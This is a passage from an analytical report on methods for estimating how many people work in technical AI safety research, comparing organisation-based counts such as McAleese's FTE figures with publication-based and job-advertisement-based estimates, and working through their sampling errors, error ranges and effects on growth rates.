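The two approaches can even show opposite trends. A reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis suggested that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety staff. If so, a ratio of 333 to 1 in 2022 would have risen to between about 410 and 520 to 1 by 2025, while safety's share of conference papers rose sixfold. Both could be true if most of the new safety papers came from people outside the organisations McAleese listed.

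### Sampling authors from a leading conference

Studies of the AI research workforce still commonly use conference authors as their sample. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, uses the 5,823 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, which had 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang analysed the careers of over 10,000 of these authors and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

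Ma and Yang continued a project by the think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Staff looked up the authors' careers on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. Ma and Yang instead used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the platform through which they submit papers to NeurIPS. Stan (2026) adds in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools helped process the data and that people checked the results.

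Drawing papers at random favours people who publish often. MacroPolo's 186 papers were about 7% of the 2,671 accepted, so someone with one paper at the conference had about a 7% chance of being in the sample, while someone with five had about a 30% chance. To describe the average author, an analyst should weight each person by the inverse of that chance, so someone with one paper would count as about 14 people and someone with five as about 3.3.

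Sampling whole papers also gives less precise results than sampling the same number of authors individually, because co-authors often work in the same place. MacroPolo reports a margin of error of 7%, which is about right for 186 independent papers. Treating the 867 authors as independent would wrongly reduce it to about 3%.

The Carnegie sample is so large that chance matters little, but it isn't random. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that it depends on authors keeping structured profiles and includes too many academics and too few people from industry. Suppose companies employ 30% of all authors. If half of the academics had a usable profile but only a sixth of the company researchers did, the sample would cover 40% of authors, as the real one does, but company researchers would make up only 12.5% of it. Ma and Yang say this imbalance doesn't change the direction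 of their results for the United States and China, but does for Europe.

Hindustan Times gives the 2022 sample as 3,153 of 9,617 authors, not MacroPolo's 867, which suggests that Ma and Yang rebuilt the earlier data for their comparison. The total number of authors rose 2.7-fold in three years, while accepted papers rose 2.2-fold. Much of the increase therefore reflects a larger conference, and some reflects more authors per paper, so it does not directly measure growth in the number of people working on AI.

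Ma and Yang present these authors as an elite, not as all AI researchers. Using the 25,677 as the denominator of a safety ratio would leave out everyone who had no paper at NeurIPS that year, including many people in McAleese's count. Following the same authors over time doesn't solve this, because a fixed group contains no newcomers and can't show how much the workforce has grown. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed such a group, 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, to see whether Chinese researchers in the United States were returning home.

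### Counting AI development jobs

AI workers can also be counted without using papers. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimate that 519,000 people in the United States had AI development jobs in March 2026. They count jobs that require specialised AI skills and contribute directly to building AI systems. This can include a project manager on a technical team but excludes people who only use AI tools.

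They made the estimate in two stages:

1. They trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs from the title and text of a job advertisement, then ran it on 484.6 million American advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. It identified 1.6 million.
2. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements that were for AI development by the number of people in that occupation, according to online staff profiles. They then added up the occupations.

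About 52% of advertisements for data scientists qualified, so 100,000 data scientists would add 52,000 people to the count. This assumes that existing jobs qualify at the same rate as advertised ones. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita cite earlier work that supports the assumption but say nobody has tested it directly for AI roles. If 30% of advertisements for data engineers involved building AI but only 10% of existing data engineers built it, the estimate for that occupation would be three times the true number.

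The accuracy test is also small. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita checked the classifier against 108 advertisements, of which 45 were for AI development. (Their results table gives 63, but the percentages fit 45.) The classifier found 43 of the 45 and wrongly added 7 others, so 86% of its selections were correct. That rate may not hold in the full dataset, where AI development jobs are as rare as safety papers were in the Tracker's early years. Wrongly selecting one advertisement in a thousand would add about 485,000 mistakes, equal to 30% of the 1.6 million.

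The choice of definition has a far larger effect. An earlier CSET report counted everyone in 54 occupations that did or could take part in AI development, and found 14 million workers in 2018. The same approach gives nearly 28 million with the 2026 data, more than 50 times the new estimate of 519,000. Even the new estimate is too broad for a count of researchers, since it includes many data engineers and software developers who build products.

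### The same unit and record for both halves

The next table divides several possible denominators by McAleese's 604 technical FTE for 2025. It also includes a publication-based count of AI researchers in China, from Zhang's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025), and a sample of the "AI talent pool" in 31 countries, which includes non-technical staff, from Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025).

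| Source | People counted | Number | Ratio to 604 FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 25,677 | 43 to 1 |
| Zhang | AI researchers in China, 2024 | 52,000 | 86 to 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | All AI researchers, a guess from 2023 | 100,000 | 166 to 1 |
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita | AI development workers in the US | 519,000 | 859 to 1 |
| Interface | Sample of the AI talent pool | 1,600,000 | 2,650 to 1 |
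| CSET's older definition | Workers in AI-related occupations in the US | 28,000,000 | 46,000 to 1 |

None of these is a sound ratio. The numerator and denominator need the same unit (people, FTE or papers) and should come from the same record, covering the same places and period.

Using one record has a further advantage, because some of its gaps cancel. Let S be the number of safety researchers on a set of author lists and N the number of all AI researchers on them. If the lists cover a share pS of safety researchers and pN of all AI researchers, safety's true share of the workforce is

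(S / N) × (pN / pS)

If the lists cover the same fraction of safety researchers as of all AI researchers, the safety share on the lists is right, even though nobody knows that fraction. Suppose the lists name 25,000 AI researchers, of whom 1,500, or 6%, work on safety. If the lists cover 60% of all AI researchers but only 30% of those in safety, the true share is 12%. The analyst therefore needs to know only the ratio of the two coverage rates, which is easier to find out than the rates themselves.

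Glass.ai's figures come closer to this standard than the ratio of 300 to 100,000, since both count people at the same four companies. But the 11,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers. If half of the employees did research or engineering, and all 373 safety staff were in that half, safety's share would be 6.8% instead of 3.4%. Another consistent ratio could come from CSET's 1.6 million job advertisements if someone trained a second classifier to pick out the safety roles. This ratio would measure safety's share of advertised jobs, including jobs that never lead to a paper.

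## How far the errors move the AI safety estimate

The corrected version of McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates 604 technical FTE and 500 non-technical FTE. An analyst can test only the technical figure against papers, because many people in policy and advocacy never write one. Author lists and staff lists can both give a technical total, but with different kinds of errors.

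### Seven errors on one scale

Each value in the size column is the figure that an error produces divided by a corrected or alternative figure. A size of 0.5 means the error produces a figure half as large, and 2 means one twice as large.

| Dataset | Error | Direction | Size | Does the size carry over to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University payrolls | Treating the authors as the whole team | Too low | 0.17 | No, because jobs, outlets and years differ |
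| AI model reports | Treating each name on the Llama 3 list as a full-time person | Too high | 1.2 to 2.5 | Only to companies with the same time thresholds |
| Papers by organisation | Giving each organisation full credit for shared papers | Too high | 1.5 for companies, 1.8 for universities | To papers, not to people |
| Three conferences | Crediting Google DeepMind only with papers it led | Too low | 0.39 | To company teams, not to the field's total |
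| 200-paper collection | Using a hand-picked set with 9.1 distinct authors per paper, compared with 3.2 in a larger one | Too high | 2.8 | Only to other small, hand-picked sets |
| Organisation by organisation | Missing organisations that already exist | Too low | 0.63 | Yes, if newer lists miss as much |
| Four AI companies | Using McAleese's figure for Anthropic instead of Glass.ai's | Too low | 0.34 | Partly, because the definitions also differ |

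Multiplying these error sizes together would be meaningless, because some apply to papers, some to names and some to staff. Only the missing organisations and the low figure for Anthropic directly affect McAleese's FTE total. The payroll error is the largest, but its size is also among the least likely to apply in other cases.

### An estimate from publications

The formulas are H = A × q / p and FTE = H × t, where H is the number of people who spent at least a tenth of 2025 on technical AI safety, the minimum in the OECD's rules.

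The AI Safety Research Tracker found 744 safety papers at three conferences in 2025, but its summary doesn't give the number of distinct authors. We therefore assume four distinct authors per paper, which makes A about 3,000 people. The list of papers is public, so anyone could replace this estimate with a real count.

Four authors per paper is consistent with other conference data. Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) lists about 25,000 authors for more than 6,500 papers, or about 3.8 per paper, and NeurIPS 2025 had 4.4. The true figure for safety papers could be higher, because someone with one safety paper and two on other subjects is counted once for one paper in the safety ratio, but once for three papers in the conference ratio. Very long author lists are unlikely to matter, since the longest in a Hugging Face dataset of accepted ICML papers has 59 names.

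| Rate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rate, q | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Coverage rate, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Time share, t | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The values of q start from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which classes 13,426 authors as safety or mixed. Of these, 27% had two or more papers. The low value roughly assumes that only these repeat authors belong to the field. The middle value adds one in five of the others (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.42). The high value assumes that everyone who wrote a real safety paper belongs, but that about 27% of the papers aren't about safety, the error rate ETO found when it tested its own classifier.

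The main evidence for p, the share of the field's members who published at the Tracker's three conferences in 2025, is that those conferences had about 60% as many safety papers as a wider set of ten. If a quarter of the members published at one of the ten, and 60% of those appeared at the three, p would be 0.15. If half published, it would be 0.3, and if everyone did, 0.6. In the university payrolls, 28% of faculty, postdocs and graduate students appeared as authors over three years, so the low value is conceivable. The high value is close to a ceiling because it requires every member to have published that year.

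The time share, t, depends on how many members work on safety full-time. The low value is 0.24, with 16% of members full-time and everyone else at the minimum of a tenth of their time (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.1). The 16% was the share of 2026 safety papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder. The middle value is 0.4, with a quarter of members full-time and the rest at a fifth of their time. The high value is 0.68, with three-fifths full-time and the rest at a fifth. None of these mixes comes from a survey.

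To get the lowest possible total, the next table combines low q and t with high p. For the highest, it does the reverse.

| Step | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors, A | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Authors in the field, A × q | 750 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Headcount, A × q / p | 1,250 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| FTE, H × t | 310 | 1,600 | 9,800 |

The highest FTE total is 31 times the lowest. Changing one input at a time while holding the others at their middle values gives much narrower ranges.

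| Input changed | FTE | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rate, 0.6 to 0.15 | 800 to 3,200 | 4.0 |
| Membership rate, 0.25 to 0.7 | 1,000 to 2,800 | 2.8 |
| Time share, 0.25 to 0.7 | 1,000 to 2,800 | 2.8 |
| Distinct authors per paper, 3.2 to 5 | 1,300 to 2,000 | 1.6 |

Coverage therefore widens the range most, and measuring it would take fairly little work. An analyst could take 100 safety researchers from staff pages and check how many appear among the authors. If 30 did, p would be about 0.3, with a typical sampling error of five percentage points, and the FTE range from coverage alone would shrink to roughly 1,400 to 1,900. The sample would have to include both university researchers and people at safety organisations, or it would measure coverage for only one group.

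The three rates are unlikely to all be at their worst values together. If their errors were independent, combining them in the usual way (adding the squares of the errors on a logarithmic scale) would give a range of about 600 to 4,600 FTE. But q and t are likely to move in opposite directions, because a stricter test of membership excludes people who spend little time on safety, so q falls and the average time share of those who remain rises. The FTE total therefore varies less than the headcount. In the middle case, counting only full-time people cuts the headcount from 4,000 to 1,000 but the FTE total only from 1,600 to 1,000.

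Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a rough outside check. He was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment. Misalignment is only part of technical AI safety, but his judgement fits the middle headcount of 4,000 much better than the highest, 14,000. He also mentioned newer, unpublished estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned from a superforecaster.

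### A correction that fails

*What holds AI safety together?*, the study of 200 hand-picked papers, found 1,815 distinct authors. In the payroll study by Ross and colleagues, 17% of university employees appeared as authors. Dividing 1,815 by 0.17 appears to give a field of about 10,700 people, but this shortcut skips most of the analysis above.

The calculation leaves out q, so it treats all 1,815 authors as current safety researchers. Some left the field years ago, and others helped with only one paper. The 17% also comes from payrolls with a different mix of jobs. More than half of the people on them were research staff or undergraduates, who rarely appear as authors.

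The periods also differ. Ross and colleagues compared staff from 2013 to 2016 with three years of articles and patents, while the 200 papers span 11 years. Author lists in machine learning can also be far more inclusive than those in the university data.

| Calculation | People |
|---|---|
| 1,815 / 0.17 | 10,700 |
| Use the 28% rate for faculty, postdocs and graduate students | 6,500 |
| Also assume that 40% of the authors belong to the field | 2,600 |
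| Also remove one author list as long as Llama 3's (557 names) | 1,800 |

The last figure isn't a usable estimate, because the coverage rate still comes from the wrong population. Ross and colleagues looked for employees on any article or patent from their team, but 200 selected papers are a small part of the field's output, so the true coverage rate could be well below 17%. At 5%, the last row would rise to about 10,000, nearly the original answer. The first calculation could therefore be close to the true number by accident, but we couldn't tell from the calculation alone.

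### An estimate from organisations

McAleese first estimated 620 technical FTE in 2025, and removing a duplicate entry lowered this to 604. About 90 of the 604 were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and about 130 were in university groups. The other 384 were mostly at nonprofits, government institutes and smaller companies. Keeping the three groups separate prevents two different corrections from adding the same missing researcher twice.

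The correction for organisations found late applies only to the 384 FTE. McAleese's 2022 edition had listed about 60% of the FTE at comparable organisations founded by 2022, or 71% if MATS counts as already listed. Dividing 384 by 0.71 adds about 160 FTE, and dividing it by 0.6 adds about 260. The low scenario adds none, on the assumption that the better search tools of 2025 found every organisation.

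For the companies, the low scenario adds 10 FTE, because a reader estimated Google DeepMind's team at more than 40 rather than 30. The other two scenarios use the 373 people Glass.ai identified for Olson at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's technical table already includes 85 FTE at these companies. If half of the 373 fit his definition, about 100 are missing from the table. If all of them fit, about 270 are missing, after also subtracting 20 people he lists as non-technical staff.

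University researchers outside the listed groups are the hardest to add to the estimate. About two-thirds of the safety papers from before 2026 had no link to a known safety organisation or funder, and at that rate 2025 had about 500 such papers. If each paper adds two people who belong to the field and appear on no other safety paper, that makes 1,000 people, or 400 FTE if they spend 40% of their time on safety.

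Some of these 1,000 people may belong to university groups that McAleese already lists, so the middle scenario subtracts all 130 of those groups' FTE, leaving 270 to add. The high scenario also allows for researchers who published nothing at the three conferences. A coverage rate of 0.6 raises the 1,000 people to about 1,670 and the addition to 540 FTE. The low scenario assumes that the listed groups already include everyone.

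| Technical FTE | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published total | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| Remove the duplicate entry | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| Add organisations found late | 0 | +160 | +260 |
| Add missing company staff | +10 | +100 | +270 |
| Add other university researchers | 0 | +270 | +540 |
| Total, rounded | 610 | 1,130 | 1,670 |

With the non-technical figure left at 500, the whole field would have about 1,100, 1,600 or 2,200 FTE, which puts McAleese's total of 1,100 at the bottom of the range. This is partly because every step in this check, apart from the duplicate, adds people. A fuller check would also look for staff at the listed organisations who don't work on safety, as at the Leverhulme Centre.

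### Where the two estimates differ

The range from organisations, 610 to 1,670 FTE, lies within the range from publications, 310 to 9,800. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because the wider range would include almost any plausible answer and the organisational estimate takes its university figures from papers. The organisational range is narrower partly because it starts from a stable figure of 604, whereas the publication estimate multiplies or divides the whole field by three uncertain rates.

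The middle estimate from publications is 1,600 FTE, about 1,000 more than McAleese's 604. It assumes that 1,000 of the 4,000 people work full-time on safety and the other 3,000 spend a fifth of their time on it. The part-time researchers, whom McAleese mostly leaves out, add 600 FTE and explain most of the difference. The remaining 400 or so would be full-time researchers missing from his list, although this split depends heavily on the assumed time shares.

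How analysts attribute papers to organisations matters much less. It doesn't affect the publication estimate, which counts every author once wherever they work. It could affect McAleese's figures for companies, because he based some of them partly on publications. If he had reached 30 FTE for Google DeepMind from the 42 papers it led, using all 107 papers with a DeepMind author would raise that figure to about 76 FTE and his technical total by 8%.

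A change in the definition of AI safety would move the total far more. When Silva and Oduro applied a narrow definition to papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety, only 27% qualified. If the same share holds for researchers, the broader definition would multiply the middle publication estimate by 3.7, from 1,600 to about 5,900 FTE. The increase could be smaller, because some people write both kinds of paper and the narrow definition already counts them.

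The definition of AI safety also affects which institutions a count must cover. Under the broad definition in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* data, Tsinghua University alone has 588 articles for 2019 to 2024. The Tracker's narrower search of three conferences found 585 papers worldwide in the same years. McAleese's technical table has one Chinese university group, with 10 FTE. An analyst using the broad definition would have to add many university departments to McAleese's list before comparing it with a total based on papers.

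### Growth rates when the errors change

An error that stays proportional to the size of the field does not affect the growth rate. If a list always includes half of the field, a rise from 400 people to 800 appears as a rise from 200 to 400, which is still a doubling. An error of constant size distorts the growth rate, so a list that always misses the same 200 people would show a rise from 200 to 600, which is a tripling.

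More generally, suppose a list includes a share c₁ of the field in the first year and c₂ in the last. Then

observed growth = true growth × (c₂ / c₁)

The technical organisations McAleese lists by name had 197 FTE in 2022 and 604 in 2025, a rise of about 45% a year. If both lists missed the same share of the field, that rate is right. But if the 2022 list had only 63% of the field's FTE and the 2025 list has all of it, the field had about 313 FTE in 2022 and grew about 25% a year.

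Whether the field grew faster or slower than he forecast also depends on how complete his 2022 list was. His model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, and the later count was 604, so the field appears to have grown faster than predicted. But if the list was 63% complete, the corrected forecast is about 770, and the field would have grown more slowly than predicted.

Publication counts are even less stable. The Tracker's safety papers rose 15.5-fold, from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025. If the number of authors rose in proportion and p and q stayed the same, the headcount also rose 15.5-fold. But the three conferences accepted about two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, which probably raised p, and an influx of researchers from other subjects may have lowered q. If p tripled and q halved, the headcount rose only 2.6-fold.

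Even a constant rate of false positives can make growth look slower than it was. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 0.3% of the papers on other subjects as safety. Those errors would account for about 15 of the 48 papers counted as safety in 2022 and 35 of the 744 in 2025. Without them, the count rises from 33 to 709, which is about a 21-fold increase instead of 15.5-fold.

Missing conferences can reverse the measured trend. *Mind the Gap!* leaves out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which weren't yet available in the official collections. An analyst who compared its paper totals for 2024 and 2025 could report a decline while the field was growing. The safest comparison uses only conferences with complete data for both years, applies the same classifier to both, and measures p and q separately for each year.
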